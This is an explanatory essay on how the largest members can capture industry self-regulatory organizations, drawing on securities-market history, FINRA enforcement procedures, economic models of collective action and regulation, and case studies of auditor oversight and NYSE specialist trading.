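# How the largest members capture industry self-regulatory bodies

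## What a self-regulatory body does and what capture means

In self-regulation, the firms in an industry set their own rules and enforce them through a body they fund, staff or govern, usually called a self-regulatory organization (SRO). Stockbrokers have had SROs for two centuries. Chemical makers, oil companies and nuclear operators formed theirs later, mostly after an accident had embarrassed the whole industry, and competing developers of advanced AI have begun to do something similar.

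The members of an SRO are rivals, and they are rarely of equal size. Critics fear that the few largest come to decide whom the body investigates, which violations it lets pass and which rules it writes. Defenders reply that large firms know the business best and lose most when a scandal damages the industry's reputation, so they police it harder than an outsider would.

An SRO admits or rejects applicants for membership, writes rules, looks for violations and punishes those it finds. It looks for violations by examining members' offices and books, watching their trades and reading complaints. Punishments range from a censure or a fine to suspension or expulsion. Each of these jobs affects competitors of people who help run the SRO.

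### From private club to legal requirement

American brokers have lived under three forms of self-regulation in turn: voluntary, supervised by a government agency, and supervised with compulsory membership.

Before 1934, self-regulation in the securities industry was voluntary. *Self-Regulation in the Securities Industry* (Jennings, 1964) describes how courts treated stock exchanges as private clubs. An exchange's constitution was a contract among its members, and judges refused to interfere with an expulsion if the exchange had followed its own rules in good faith. Exchanges could therefore discipline members quickly, but they did not always do so. A New York commission that studied speculation after the panic of 1907 thought that comradeship among members had led them to overlook one another's misconduct. A few years later, a congressional committee found that the New York Stock Exchange's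 authorities had known of manipulative trading schemes and had not acted effectively against them.

Dealers in the over-the-counter market, who traded directly with one another instead of on an exchange, organized only after the crash of 1929 wrecked their reputation. In 1936 they set up a voluntary national association, the Investment Bankers Conference. Only 1,700 of the country's 6,000 dealers joined, according to the *Concept Release Concerning Self-Regulation* (2004), a public review by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that oversees the industry's self-regulation. Dealers with misconduct to hide had no reason to join, and the association had no power over those who stayed out.

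Congress chose supervised self-regulation, in which a government agency approves the body's rules and can review or punish its conduct. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 required the existing exchanges to register with the SEC and act as SROs. The Maloney Act of 1938 extended the scheme to over-the-counter dealers, who founded the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) under it in 1939.

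NASD membership was still formally voluntary, but most firms could not afford to stay out, because members traded with one another at wholesale prices while outsiders paid the same price as the public. By Jennings's figures, 4,771 of the 5,724 registered firms, or 83%, belonged at the end of 1962. The large firms that stayed out were mutual-fund sales organizations that sold directly to the public, needed no discount from other dealers and refused to submit to the NASD.

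How well this supervision worked depended on the SEC. The SEC Historical Society's *The Institution of Experience* describes an early case in which it did work. In 1942 the NASD imposed a minimum-capital rule to weed out less reputable firms, and the SEC disallowed it because the Maloney Act called for an association open to the whole industry. The rule can be seen as protecting customers or as protecting established firms from competition, and the SEC did not have to decide which. But Jennings called the SEC "a rather tame watchdog" because in thirty years it had used its power to alter an exchange's existing rules only once.

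Federal law now requires every broker-dealer to belong to an SRO. The main one is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which the NASD and the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange formed in 2007. Because membership is compulsory, expulsion can end a firm's business. *Why FINRA Might Overhaul Its Arbitration System*, in The Daily Upside, reported that FINRA tried to expel a member, which would in effect have shut the firm out of the industry, and that three federal judges blocked the expulsion in November 2024 because the SEC had to review it. Compulsory membership helps small firms by preventing larger rivals from avoiding the rules by staying outside, but it also leaves a small firm with nowhere to go if the SRO treats it unfairly.

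### Why governments allow it

Supporters of self-regulation usually cite expertise first. People who work in the trade understand its intricate practices sooner than a distant official does, and they can act faster. Self-regulation also saves public money, because members fund the policing through their fees. In 1938, Congress expected that regulating entirely through government would require "a pronounced expansion" of the SEC, more branch offices and a large increase in public spending. An SRO can also hold its members to standards above the law. Brokers' SROs require "just and equitable principles of trade", which lets them discipline conduct that is unethical but legal. Congress reviewed the arrangement in 1975 and kept it, though it conceded that the SROs had not always performed as hoped.

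Self-regulation is attractive because the people being regulated supply the expertise and the money, but this also creates a conflict of interest. A major SEC study of 1963 concluded that SROs naturally tend to protect their members and that their regulatory work falters without vigilant oversight. In its 2004 release, the SEC attributed the pressure on SROs to members' control of funding and governance, their influence over staff, and the size of some members. One member of the National Stock Exchange generated about 47% of that exchange's transaction charges in 2003, up from 29% the year before. The SEC reasoned that an SRO so dependent on one customer might fail to enforce its rules against that customer while enforcing them against smaller members, and might avoid writing rules that would disrupt an important member's business. The SEC called its evidence anecdotal, and the figures show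 that the exchange depended on one member but not whether this affected its regulation.

### One complaint, from receipt to sanction

Suppose a customer writes to FINRA that her broker has been churning her account, trading excessively to earn commissions. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 09-17*, a 2009 public guide to its enforcement process, describes how her complaint would be handled, though FINRA has since changed some of the steps.

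The letter may never reach an enforcement lawyer. Staff who examine firms and review customer complaints can ask the firm for information, and they decide how thoroughly to investigate. If they think the matter deserves formal discipline, they consult the enforcement department and refer it. FINRA's chief executive, Robert Cook, says in *Report from External Review of FINRA's Enforcement Program* that most enforcement matters begin as referrals from other departments. Much of the selection therefore happens before anyone opens an enforcement file. FINRA's *Enhancing Enforcement* describes how it now also warns firms about certain potential problems so that they can fix them outside the enforcement program.

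If her complaint gets through, investigators can demand documents and sworn testimony from the firm and its brokers, who can be fined, suspended or barred from the industry if they don't comply. The investigators and their managers decide how much to demand and from whom. Under the newer procedures, investigators normally contact the firm before sending a demand so that it can ask questions and clarify the scope.

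After FINRA gathers the facts, a senior manager oversees the charging decision, which determines whether a suspected violation becomes a formal disciplinary case. This requires judging whether somebody appears to have broken a rule and whether the breach merits formal discipline. If the violation is minor and harmed neither customers nor the market, FINRA may close the matter with a cautionary letter, which is not formal discipline and does not go on the broker's record in the industry's central registration database. What counts as minor is open to interpretation.

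If the manager favors charges, the staff call the broker or his lawyer and explain the proposed case. The broker has 30 days to argue in writing that FINRA should not bring it. FINRA has lifted the page limit on these replies, which presumably most helps respondents who can pay for long ones. Many respondents open settlement talks instead of replying. A committee of senior managers then reviews significant or novel cases, recommends the charges and a range of sanctions, and considers whether the respondent has earned credit for extraordinary cooperation.

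After that an Office of Disciplinary Affairs, which took no part in the investigation, must approve every settlement and every complaint before FINRA issues it. Brokers therefore have several layers of review to protect them against weak charges. The 2009 notice contains no matching requirement for decisions to drop a case, so a customer whose complaint the staff wrongly drop has to trust the managers who supervised that decision. Outsiders usually won't find out either, since investigations are confidential. FINRA's *Behind the Process* (2021), a podcast on the enforcement process, lists "no action" among the possible outcomes and calls it "the one you never hear about".

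If the broker contests the charges, a hearing officer employed by FINRA and two panelists from the industry hear the case. He can appeal to FINRA's National Adjudicatory Council, then to the SEC, then to a federal court of appeals. Most cases settle long before that.

At FINRA, paid staff make nearly every decision up to the hearing. At the old NASD, committees of member firms decided whether to bring charges at all, until the SEC ended that arrangement in 1996. FINRA's staff answer to a board on which public governors, who are meant to be independent of the industry, outnumber industry governors. FINRA asked the SEC in November 2026 to let it reverse that majority, according to Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules Imposed After 1996 SEC Enforcement* (2026).

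### Telling capture from its lookalikes

Self-regulatory bodies need all this discretion to do their job, but it can be abused. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, complained that people blame capture for almost any regulatory failure, and offered a strict definition. Regulation is captured when it is "consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest" and toward the industry's interest, by the industry's own intent and action. They had government agencies in mind. To establish capture, a critic must give an account of the public interest that could turn out to be wrong, show that policy moved away from it and toward the industry's interest, and show that the industry deliberately caused an appreciable part of that shift.

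Capture by large members is narrower. It is the steady steering of an SRO's decisions toward the commercial interests of its largest members and away from the body's stated purpose, so a single favor does not qualify. This definition uses the stated purpose instead of the public interest because people disagree about what the public interest is, whereas an SRO's purpose is usually written in a charter or statute. A ProMarket essay suggests a similar approach for government agencies, with the legislature's intent as one feasible benchmark.

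Capture can make regulation stricter or weaker. Older writers on capture worried about rules that keep newcomers out. Carpenter and Moss think the more common problem in recent decades has been what they call corrosive capture, where firms get rules weakened or left unenforced. A large member of an SRO could want leniency for itself and strictness for its smaller rivals. That strictness is selective enforcement, which means applying the same rules more strictly to some members than to others for reasons not found in the rules.

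Several other things produce results that look like capture by the largest members. For example, an SRO can serve all its members, including the small ones, at the public's expense. The NASD's wholesale discount, which the SEC Historical Society describes as government-sanctioned cartelization, benefited both small and large members and hurt outsiders.

Honest priority-setting is harder to distinguish from capture, because no enforcement staff can pursue every matter. *Recommendations Based on Review of FINRA Enforcement Program* (Eckert and Paredes, 2026) advised FINRA that dropping a matter beyond a certain point can be the best use of its resources, and that it should carefully consider alternatives to formal action. FINRA had engaged the two men, who described their advice as personal judgment rather than data-driven analysis. National Law Review's *FINRA Considers Substantial Changes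 to Enforcement Program* noted that the proposals would address many longstanding complaints by member firms. None of this makes the advice bad, and any prosecutor would recognize it. But a captured body would give the same explanation for dropping a case against a favored firm. The test is whether the body set its priorities beforehand and applied them to firms of every size.

A self-regulatory body can also fail through incompetence. The early NASD ran on unpaid committees, and in 1947 it had enough staff to examine only a third of its members' main offices in a year. A body like that will miss a lot of misconduct even if nobody wants it to. Its misses should benefit large and small firms about equally, though a small staff may overlook more at a large firm because the books are harder to read. If the large members deliberately keep the staff small, the incompetence is a result of capture.

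Three kinds of evidence help to sort these cases.

| Explanation | Who influenced the decision | Did it depart from the written rules? | Who gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture by large members | Large members or people close to them, repeatedly | Yes, or like cases got unlike treatment | Large members, often at the expense of smaller ones |
| Capture by the whole industry | Members generally | Often not, because the rules themselves are soft | Nearly all members, at the public's expense |
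| Honest priority-setting | Staff following criteria set in advance | No | Firms with less serious violations, whatever their size |
| Incompetence | Nobody in particular | Yes, haphazardly | Whoever happened to escape notice |

People are most tempted to rely on the evidence in the last column, but it is the weakest on its own. Carpenter and Moss point out that a firm can gain from a decision through coincidence, through a mistake, or because a rule that serves the public happens to suit it too. Evidence of motive doesn't prove capture either. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law that created the new Interstate Commerce Commission, because the commission would come round to the railroads' view. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as evidence that the railroads had captured the commission, but it shows only that one man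 with an interest in the outcome expected them to.

A firm's involvement in a disciplinary decision is suspicious in itself at a government agency, but an SRO's charter may give members seats on its committees. Minutes showing that a large firm's executive attended a meeting are therefore weak evidence of capture. Stronger evidence would show that the firm had a stake in the matter and that the executive's participation changed the result. Compliance with the written rules doesn't rule out capture either, because the rules leave so much to judgment that an SRO can favor a member without breaking them. The most useful evidence is often a comparison of two similar violations, one by a large firm and one by a small firm, that had different outcomes for no reason found in the rules.

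Carpenter and Moss admit that requiring proof of intent will leave some real capture undiagnosed, but they accept this because they think false alarms are more common. The requirement probably misses more capture at SROs, because the proof would be in case files, committee minutes and telephone calls that the body keeps confidential. Such evidence tends to come out only when somebody with the power to compel its disclosure investigates.

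## Why the largest members gain control

Running an SRO is expensive because its committees need skilled people to draft rules and read case files, and somebody has to pay for that work. *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), by the economist Mancur Olson, argues that the members of a group often won't pay for something that benefits all of them. A member that contributes nothing still benefits if the others do the work, so each member compares the full cost of contributing with only its own share of the benefit. In a group of many small members, every share may be too small to justify the cost, but a member with a large enough share may pay for everything itself.

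### One large firm and thirty small ones

In a hypothetical industry with yearly revenue of $10 billion, one firm has 40% of the revenue and thirty small firms have 2% each. Their self-regulatory body is drafting a rule, and each firm would gain 0.1% of its own revenue by getting the wording it wants. A place on the drafting committee costs $0.5 million a year, mostly in senior staff time.

| | Large firm | One small firm | Thirty small firms together |
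|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly revenue | $4 billion | $0.2 billion | $6 billion |
| Value of the preferred wording (0.1% of revenue) | $4 million | $0.2 million | $6 million |
| Gain or loss after paying for one committee place | +$3.5 million | −$0.3 million | +$5.5 million |
| Loss from an industry scandal (1% of revenue) | $40 million | $2 million | $60 million |

The large firm joins the committee because it gains a net $3.5 million by doing so. Each small firm would lose a net $0.3 million by joining, so none of them does, even though together they have more at stake than the large firm.

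The small firms could share a representative. Three of them together have $0.6 million at stake, which is more than a representative would cost, and if all thirty contributed, each would pay less than $17,000. But each would rather let the others pay. A trade association of small firms can solve this problem by collecting dues, and where one works well, the large firm loses much of its advantage.

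The large firm's advantage also depends on how much the rule matters. With these costs, the large firm will take part if a rule is worth more than 0.0125% of its revenue, and a small firm will take part if it is worth more than 0.25%. Only the large firm will take part in matters between those two levels, which probably include much of an SRO's routine work, such as definitions, exemptions and examination schedules. Many small firms would take part if a rule threatened to put them out of business.

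This reasoning assumes that a firm that takes part always gets the outcome it wants. If taking part raised the large firm's chance of success by only ten percentage points, doing so would be worth $0.4 million, and the large firm would not take part either. But a committee seat usually gives a firm a say on many rules each year.

Capture requires the large firm to want something that the SRO's stated purpose doesn't support, so a large firm that does all the committee work has not necessarily captured the SRO. If every firm wants the same wording, the small firms get their $6 million benefit without doing any of the work. Olson emphasized this possibility and thought that the small members of a group tend to exploit the large ones.

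### What large firms want from rules

George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and operates mainly for its benefit. An industry can ask the government for money, limits on new competitors, measures against substitute products or help in fixing prices. Stigler thought it would usually prefer limits on new competitors to money, because it would have to share a subsidy with every newcomer. He noted that the Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. In interstate trucking, the number of licensed carriers fell from 20,788 in 1945 to 15,923 in 1959, although the freight they hauled grew immensely.

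Stigler wrote about government agencies, but a self-regulatory body with compulsory membership has similar power over who may enter a trade and on what terms.

ProMarket (2021) traces part of Stigler's theory to Olson's argument that a compact group of producers organizes more easily than a mass of consumers who each lose a little. Stigler was cautious about extending this to differences among industries, calling it only a plausible conjecture that a more concentrated industry can put more resources into getting the laws it wants. His statistical evidence was also mixed. When he tested whether larger and more urban occupations obtained licensing laws earlier, over half of his estimates were not statistically significant. Another ProMarket essay, written fifty years after Stigler's article, criticizes him for overclaiming in his famous sentence about regulation being acquired by industry.

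Stigler also had evidence that small firms can benefit from politics. In 1959 the US government limited oil imports and gave each refinery a quota. The smallest refineries could import 11.4% of the oil they processed each day and the largest only 3.8%. He concluded that small firms have more influence in a regulated industry than in an open market, because political decisions depend on firms' political strength as well as their output.

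Large firms may not always win control of an SRO, because small firms are numerous and can outvote them when decisions are put to a vote. An SRO that gave each member one vote and paid for its own experts might well favor its small members. But large firms have more to offer an SRO that depends on its members for money and unpaid work.

A large firm can also benefit from strict rules that it has to obey itself. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, analyzed an industry with one dominant firm and a fringe of small competitors that follow its price. The dominant firm can raise every firm's production costs, for example by promoting a mandatory product standard. The small firms then produce less or charge more, so the dominant firm can sell the same quantity at a higher price. Its profit rises if the price increases by more than its average cost.

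In the paper's notation, the dominant firm's sales are x = D(p) − S(p, a), where D is what customers buy at price p, S is what the small firms supply, and a is how far the dominant firm pursues the costly strategy. Raising a reduces S, so the dominant firm sells more at any given price.

Suppose a standard adds $2 to the cost of each unit a small firm makes and $0.50 to the cost of each unit the dominant firm makes. If customers will buy the same quantity at almost any price, the price rises by nearly $2 and the dominant firm gains about $1.50 a unit. If customers have good alternatives and the price rises by only $0.40, the dominant firm earns $0.10 less on each unit, assuming its sales don't change. So this strategy works best when customers have few good alternatives.

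Salop and Scheffman thought raising rivals' costs had advantages over the older tactic of driving rivals out with low prices. A firm that cuts prices loses money now in the hope of profits later, whereas raising rivals' costs can be profitable immediately, even if no rival leaves the market. They cited an analysis of the coal industry in which an industry-wide wage contract burdened the small, labor-intensive producers more than the large, mechanized ones. Their paper is mainly theoretical, though, and doesn't show how often firms succeed at this.

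Fixed costs can do similar damage. If a rule requires every member to have a compliance department costing $2 million a year, the large firm in the example spends 0.05% of its revenue on it and each small firm spends 1%. The rule may still be a good one. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) recounts the economist Sam Peltzman's point that requirements to prove new drugs safe and effective are easier for large companies to bear than for small innovators. He made a similar point about the 2010 Dodd-Frank law, which aimed to make banks safer and led many smaller banks to exit. A large firm can therefore support a costly rule both for its safety benefits and for its effect on competitors, and outsiders may never learn which mattered more.

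### Why a whole industry may police itself too little

Members may also agree on leniency at their customers' expense. Peter DeMarzo, Michael Fishman and Kathleen Hagerty published a model of this in 2005. Van Koten and Ortmann (2014) explain the model and test it with an experiment in *Self-Regulatory Organizations under the Shadow of Governmental Oversight*.

The model has four players: clients, the agents who invest for them, the agents' SRO and the government. An investment turns out well or badly, and only the agent sees which. A dishonest agent can report a good result as bad and keep the difference. The SRO chooses how often to investigate reports of bad results. The government sees that choice and decides whether to add its own investigations. Clients then decide whether to invest and what success fee to offer. An agent caught lying pays a fine.

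Clients can keep an agent honest by relying on the fine or by paying him well for reporting a good result. If the SRO seldom investigates, the fine is little threat, so they have to pay more. Suppose an agent could hide a $100 gain and would lose all of it if someone investigated. With a 30% chance of investigation, lying earns him $70 on average, so he needs a fee of about $70 to tell the truth. If the chance is 70%, $30 is enough. (The agents in the model dislike risk, so they would accept somewhat less.)

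Agents therefore profit from a lax SRO even if none of them cheats, because clients pay extra for honesty. The SRO chooses the rate of investigation that earns its members the most in total, which DeMarzo and his colleagues showed is lower than the rate clients would choose. That rate isn't necessarily zero, because clients with good alternatives would leave if the SRO stopped investigating.

The possibility of government action changes the SRO's calculation. Van Koten and Ortmann worked out the payoffs for a simplified version in which the SRO and the government can each investigate never, 32% or 67% of the time. Government investigations cost four times as much as the SRO's, and clients pay for both.

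| SRO's investigation rate | Members' payoff if the government does nothing | Government's best response | Members' payoff after that response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 10 | Investigate at 67% | 8 |
| 32% | 17 | Investigate at a further 32% | 10 |
| 67% | 11 | Do nothing | 11 |

Left alone, the self-regulatory organization (SRO) investigates 32% of the time, which gives it its highest possible payoff, 17. If it expects the government to respond, it investigates 67% of the time, which keeps the government out. The clients' payoff then rises from 7 to 13.

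The SRO prefers the stricter policy by a margin of only 11 to 10, so small changes in the assumptions can reverse the result. In six of the eight versions that Van Koten and Ortmann calculated, the SRO investigates enough to keep the government out entirely. In the other two, it stays at the lower rate and lets the government make up the difference. When Van Koten and Ortmann had people play the SRO and the government, the results matched the model's predictions. This shows that people can find the profitable move when they are shown the payoffs, but real SROs are not shown them.

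Other models also support having a government in the background. Núñez Errázuriz (2000), in *A repeated game of self regulation*, studied an SRO that deals repeatedly with consumers who cannot perfectly observe fraud or the SRO's vigilance. He identified five obstacles to vigilance, but found that public regulation alongside the SRO could improve its incentives. DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty (2007), in *Reputations, Investigations and Self Regulation*, pointed out that clients can punish a suspected cheat by taking their business elsewhere, and that an SRO's investigations may partly replace that punishment. The agents can then be better off and their clients worse off than if the SRO had never investigated anyone.

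The 2005 model can't show why the largest members would gain control, because it assumes all members are alike. Clients differ in their alternatives, but the SRO maximizes its members' total profit. No member has to pay for committee work or gains from a competitor's trouble, and the SRO investigates everyone at the same rate. The model therefore explains capture by the whole industry but leaves out selective enforcement. Once members differ in size, Olson's argument suggests which of them will do the SRO's work, and Salop and Scheffman's suggests why those firms may favor rules that are expensive for everyone else.

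### Why a large firm might want strict policing

Defenders of self-regulation can use the same imaginary industry to argue the opposite. A scandal that costs every firm 1% of its revenue costs the large firm $40 million and each small firm $2 million. The large firm therefore has the strongest reason to prevent one, and Olson's logic implies that it will pay to do so. Suppose an inspection program cost $10 million a year and cut the yearly chance of such a scandal by 30 percentage points. It would save the large firm an average of $12 million a year, so the large firm would gain even if it funded the whole program itself. Each small firm would save only $600,000 a year on average, far less than the program's cost.

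I find nothing wrong with this arithmetic, but wanting an industry policed is different from wanting to be policed.

 

Suppose the large firm has broken a rule and will gain $4 million if the SRO overlooks the violation, but overlooking it raises the chance of a scandal. A scandal would cost the large firm $40 million and the industry as a whole $100 million. The firm therefore prefers leniency only if the added risk is below ten percentage points, where its expected loss is less than $4 million. The industry as a whole is better off with enforcement once the added risk passes four points. Between four and ten points, the firm prefers leniency even though enforcement would be better for the industry.

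A small firm that breaks the same rule gains $0.2 million and risks $2 million, so it also breaks even at an added risk of ten percentage points. But the industry should want the rule enforced against it once the added risk passes 0.2 points. The small firm's interest therefore conflicts with the industry's between 0.2 and ten points, a much wider range than a large firm's does, which supports the defenders' view that large firms make better guardians.

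However, the large firm gains nothing from leniency toward a small one. If a small firm's violation raises the risk of a scandal by even one percentage point, the large firm's expected loss is $0.4 million, so it will want the SRO to act. A large firm in control of the SRO would therefore punish small firms for violations it would excuse in itself, even while sincerely concerned about the industry's reputation. This bias would shrink if the large firm's own violations were much more likely to cause a scandal, as they may be when they affect twenty times as many customers.

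A large firm's incentive to police the other members depends mostly on whom the public blames when one of them fails. If customers and politicians blame the whole industry, as nuclear operators expect them to, the large firm has good reason to police everyone. But it may profit from a small firm's scandal if customers can tell the two apart and switch to the large firm.

The threat of government action and the size of the gain matter too. If a scandal would bring regulation costing 5% of revenue instead of 1%, the large firm's break-even point falls from ten percentage points to two. If the violation is worth 1% of revenue instead of 0.1%, the firm gains $40 million and will want leniency unless a scandal is certain. Delay also favors leniency, since an executive who expects to retire before anyone discovers the problem may hardly count the loss.

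The reputation argument is strongest for visible failures that soon hurt everyone, and weakest for profitable practices that customers can't detect. Strict rules alone aren't good evidence for the argument, because a large firm might support the same rules to burden its rivals.

### How large members exert influence

Large members gain control most directly through seats on boards and committees. The SEC noted in 2004 that members had historically controlled the boards and key committees of self-regulatory organizations, and that large members had at times held a majority or a substantial share of the NASD's board. Market makers, the firms that quote prices to buy and sell shares, also had many seats on its disciplinary committees. A seat gives a firm a vote, early knowledge of proposals, and a chance to shape them before the vote. A board with independent directors still needs members' advice.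 When the New York Stock Exchange adopted a fully independent board in 2003, it also created a 22-person advisory board to represent its main constituencies.

Fees give large members influence even without a seat. If members of the imaginary industry paid fees in proportion to revenue, the large firm would supply 40% of the SRO's budget. Where membership is voluntary, the firm could threaten to leave and take that money with it. Compulsory membership weakens the threat, but a member of an exchange can still send its trades elsewhere. As firms consolidate, an exchange depends more on its largest members. At the New York Stock Exchange, the number of specialist firms, which ran the auctions for particular stocks, fell from 27 to 7 between 1999 and 2002.

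Large firms can more easily afford to lend experts to the SRO. A specialist whose time costs $0.5 million a year takes 0.0125% of the large firm's revenue and 0.25% of a small firm's. The SRO gets knowledge it might not be able to afford otherwise. The expert may be honest, but he has learned the trade at one company and is likely to regard its practices as normal. His influence is hard to measure because a biased expert and an unbiased one will often recommend the same thing.

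Job prospects could similarly influence an SRO's staff. ProMarket's account of Stigler's theory includes later employment among the rewards an industry can offer politicians. An SRO's examiner may also hope for a job in the industry, and the largest firm probably has the most jobs to offer. This could make her reluctant to offend that firm. But it could also make her more thorough, since a firm that wants to avoid violations has reason to hire someone who is good at finding them.

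Members also control much of the information an SRO needs. An SRO learns about a firm largely from the firm's own records and staff, and a large firm's business is harder for an outsider to reconstruct. Information can also flow from an SRO to its members. When the Pacific Exchange proposed an arrangement that would affiliate it with one of its members, a broker called Wave Securities, the SEC worried that the exchange might give Wave better access to information or faster trading than Wave's competitors got. The SEC approved the arrangement in 2001 on conditions that included the exchange not being the SRO primarily responsible for examining Wave.

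### The auditors who stopped paying their overseer

In 2000, the accounting profession openly used funding as a means of influence. American firms that audited public companies belonged to the SEC Practice Section, which, despite its name, was part of the profession's own association, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. Dues from the section's members paid for the Public Oversight Board, an independent five-member body that monitored the profession's self-regulation.

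The trouble started with the rules that bar auditors from investing in the companies they audit. An SEC review found more than 8,000 violations at PricewaterhouseCoopers, one of the five largest firms. The SEC then asked the board to review auditor independence at the eight largest firms, and the board presented a plan to the section's planning subcommittee.

Brumbeloe (2000), the section's director, sent the subcommittee's answer on May 3. The section would not pay any invoice that included charges for the special reviews until it and the board had decided to hold the reviews and all parties had agreed on the work plan. The section also put off the board's request for a member firm to volunteer to help revise the plan. This left the board without the money and help it needed to examine the firms.

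Part of this has an innocent explanation, since someone who pays for a large investigation can reasonably ask what it will involve. Journal of Accountancy's *SEC Renews Push for More Oversight of Auditors* (2000) also reports that the section described the refusal as a temporary suspension. But the section's condition gave the profession a veto over an investigation of its own leading firms. Arthur Levitt, the SEC's chairman, said the decision raised "serious questions as to the profession's commitment to self-regulation."

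The eight largest firms had an obvious interest in the decision, but Brumbeloe did not name the subcommittee's members or say which firms favored the refusal. His letter is therefore good evidence that the industry's organization obstructed a review of its largest members, but weaker evidence that those members ordered it to.

The firms did not all take the same side in public. According to Consulting Magazine's *Auditor Independence* (2008), James Schiro, the chief executive of PricewaterhouseCoopers, offered to pay his firm's share and urged the others to do the same. He called obstruction of the reviews "contrary to the profession's interests". His firm had already been through an SEC review and had less to lose from another. It may also have wanted its competitors to face the same scrutiny.

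After the protests, the accountants' institute took steps to let the board continue its work, and one of its senior vice presidents said funding had been fully restored. This fits the prediction that an industry will police itself more when the government might step in, although in this case it also took public embarrassment.

The board later gained independence on paper through a new charter that let it set its own budget, up to an initial ceiling of $5.2 million, and appoint its own members. Soon afterwards, in January 2002, it voted to dissolve itself, and it closed that May (Public Oversight Board, 2002). The SEC later cited the board's ineffectiveness as one reason for proposing new rules for overseeing auditors.

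## How serious violations by leading members go unpunished

The accountants put their refusal to pay in a letter, but an SRO can protect its leading members without doing so. It is most likely to leave a violation unpunished when it is profitable, routine and common among its central members, because people in the trade may no longer consider it wrongdoing.

A self-regulatory body may not look for violations by its leading members, for example by never asking for the records that would show them. If it finds a violation, it may treat it as a commercial matter between the firm and its customer, and close the case once the firm has repaid the customer. It may also set fines too low to deter violations. If a violation earns $1,000 and the body catches one in twenty, the fine has to exceed $20,000 to make violations unprofitable on average. Or the body may wait for outside prosecutors, who can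 take years to act.

Honest bodies with old computers, small budgets or inexperienced staff do all of these things too. Evidence of capture must therefore include something those weaknesses can't explain, such as a warning that the body understood and could easily have acted on.

### Floor brokers at the New York Stock Exchange

In the 1990s about 500 members of the New York Stock Exchange worked as independent floor brokers, carrying out other people's orders on the trading floor for a commission. They saw the market move before the public did, so federal law generally barred them from trading there for themselves. An account counted as a broker's own if he took a share of its profits, whatever name was on it.

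Between about 1993 and early 1998, groups of floor brokers traded for accounts whose profits they secretly shared. In one scheme, according to the charges, brokers traded through accounts in the name of the Oakford Corporation and took 70% to 90% of the profits or losses. The SEC alleged that the defendants made $11.1 million unlawfully. Prosecutors later said they had probable cause to believe that 64 floor brokers had shared in the profits of accounts they traded for.

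The exchange already knew that such arrangements might be illegal. A committee of its members reported in January 1992 that a broker whose pay depended on a trade's profitability could become, in effect, his customer's "partner" and fall under the ban. Yet the exchange checked only that brokers had sent out commission bills. It did not examine how they calculated the commissions, or routinely look at what customers paid them. It also suspended its random checks on floor brokers several times, most notably from August 1995 to December 1997, when it moved the staff to work on tips and complaints. It learned of the Oakford scheme from federal prosecutors in late 1997.

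The SEC's *In the Matter of New York Stock Exchange, Inc* (1999) found that the exchange's inspections were inadequate given the resources reasonably available to it. The exchange settled without admitting or denying the findings about its supervision.

A staff shortage helps explain the suspended checks, since the exchange gave those employees other work. But it doesn't explain why nobody asked about pay in the six years after the committee's report, which would have required no advanced technology or rare expertise. The exchange seems to have preferred not to ask its members how they earned their money. This is still poor evidence of capture by large members, because independent floor brokers were individual traders, not the exchange's biggest firms.

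### The specialists who traded ahead of customers

Specialists, who ran the exchange's auctions, had a more central role. When one customer's order to buy could meet another's order to sell, a specialist had to match them and keep his own firm out of the trade.

Suppose a specialist offers to buy shares at $20.00 and sell them at $20.05. Two customers arrive, one wanting to sell 1,000 shares and the other wanting to buy 1,000. If he buys from the first at $20.00 and sells to the second at $20.05, his firm makes $50 that belonged to the customers. This is called interpositioning. In trading ahead, he fills only one of the two orders from his firm's account, and the other customer then gets a worse price.

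The SEC's *In the Matter of New York Stock Exchange, Inc* (2005) estimated that these practices cost customers more than $158 million between 1999 and 2003. All seven firms that acted as specialists in shares were involved.

The exchange had run an automated system for detecting trading ahead since the late 1980s. It produced an alert only if the customer's order had been visible to the specialist for 90 seconds, later cut to 60, and the gap between the specialist's buying and selling prices was at least 6.25 cents. That had once been the minimum price step, but the exchange kept the threshold for nearly a year and a half after the minimum fell to one cent. The five-cent gap in the example would have produced no alert until June 2002.

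Until June 2002, analysts generally reviewed each firm's alerts for only one randomly chosen day a month, and usually had to check no more than three of them. They referred likely violations to investigators only if they saw a pattern.

| Stage, 1999 to 2002 | Number |
|---|---|
| Automated alerts | Nearly 4,000 |
| Alerts referred for investigation | About 200 |
| Letters of admonition | 6 |
| Fines | 24, totaling about $17,500 |
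| Referrals to the enforcement division | 0 |

Customers lost roughly $9,000 for every dollar of these fines, although the estimate of their losses also covers 2003. One firm received a fine in 1996 for 28 instances of trading ahead, a caution in 1998 for 24 more, and a $1,000 fine in 1999 for another 30. The exchange did not increase its surveillance of the firm, and the SEC compared the penalties to "traffic tickets".

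The choice of rule helped keep the penalties small. One exchange rule expressly prohibited trading ahead, but it generally required proof of intent, and citing it would have sent the case to the enforcement division. Analysts almost always cited a different rule, which needed no such proof and let the surveillance staff settle the matter informally. Investigators then made little effort to find out whether the specialist had acted deliberately, beyond asking the firm, which always called the trades accidental. Yet trading ahead took several more keystrokes on the specialist's workstation than matching two customers, which took two.

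Other staff treated violations as a commercial matter. The unit that handled complaints generally took no disciplinary action if the firm agreed to repay the customer. Investigators dropped one possible case of interpositioning because the customer had lost only $37, and they assumed no specialist would knowingly break the law for so little. But specialists could make a great deal of money by interpositioning often, and few customers would notice.

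### What explains the exchange's leniency

Weak technology explains part of the failure. The exchange had no automated way to detect interpositioning until late 2002, but it built one within months of deciding to. It could have improved its existing alerts just by adjusting their settings. An employee tried a narrower price gap in 2001 and 2002 and got many more alerts. The exchange's internal auditors warned in 1999 that the 90-second limit would let self-interested specialists escape notice. In 1996 the surveillance division agreed to the auditors' proposal to draw alerts from a whole week instead of a single day, but it took six years to make the change.

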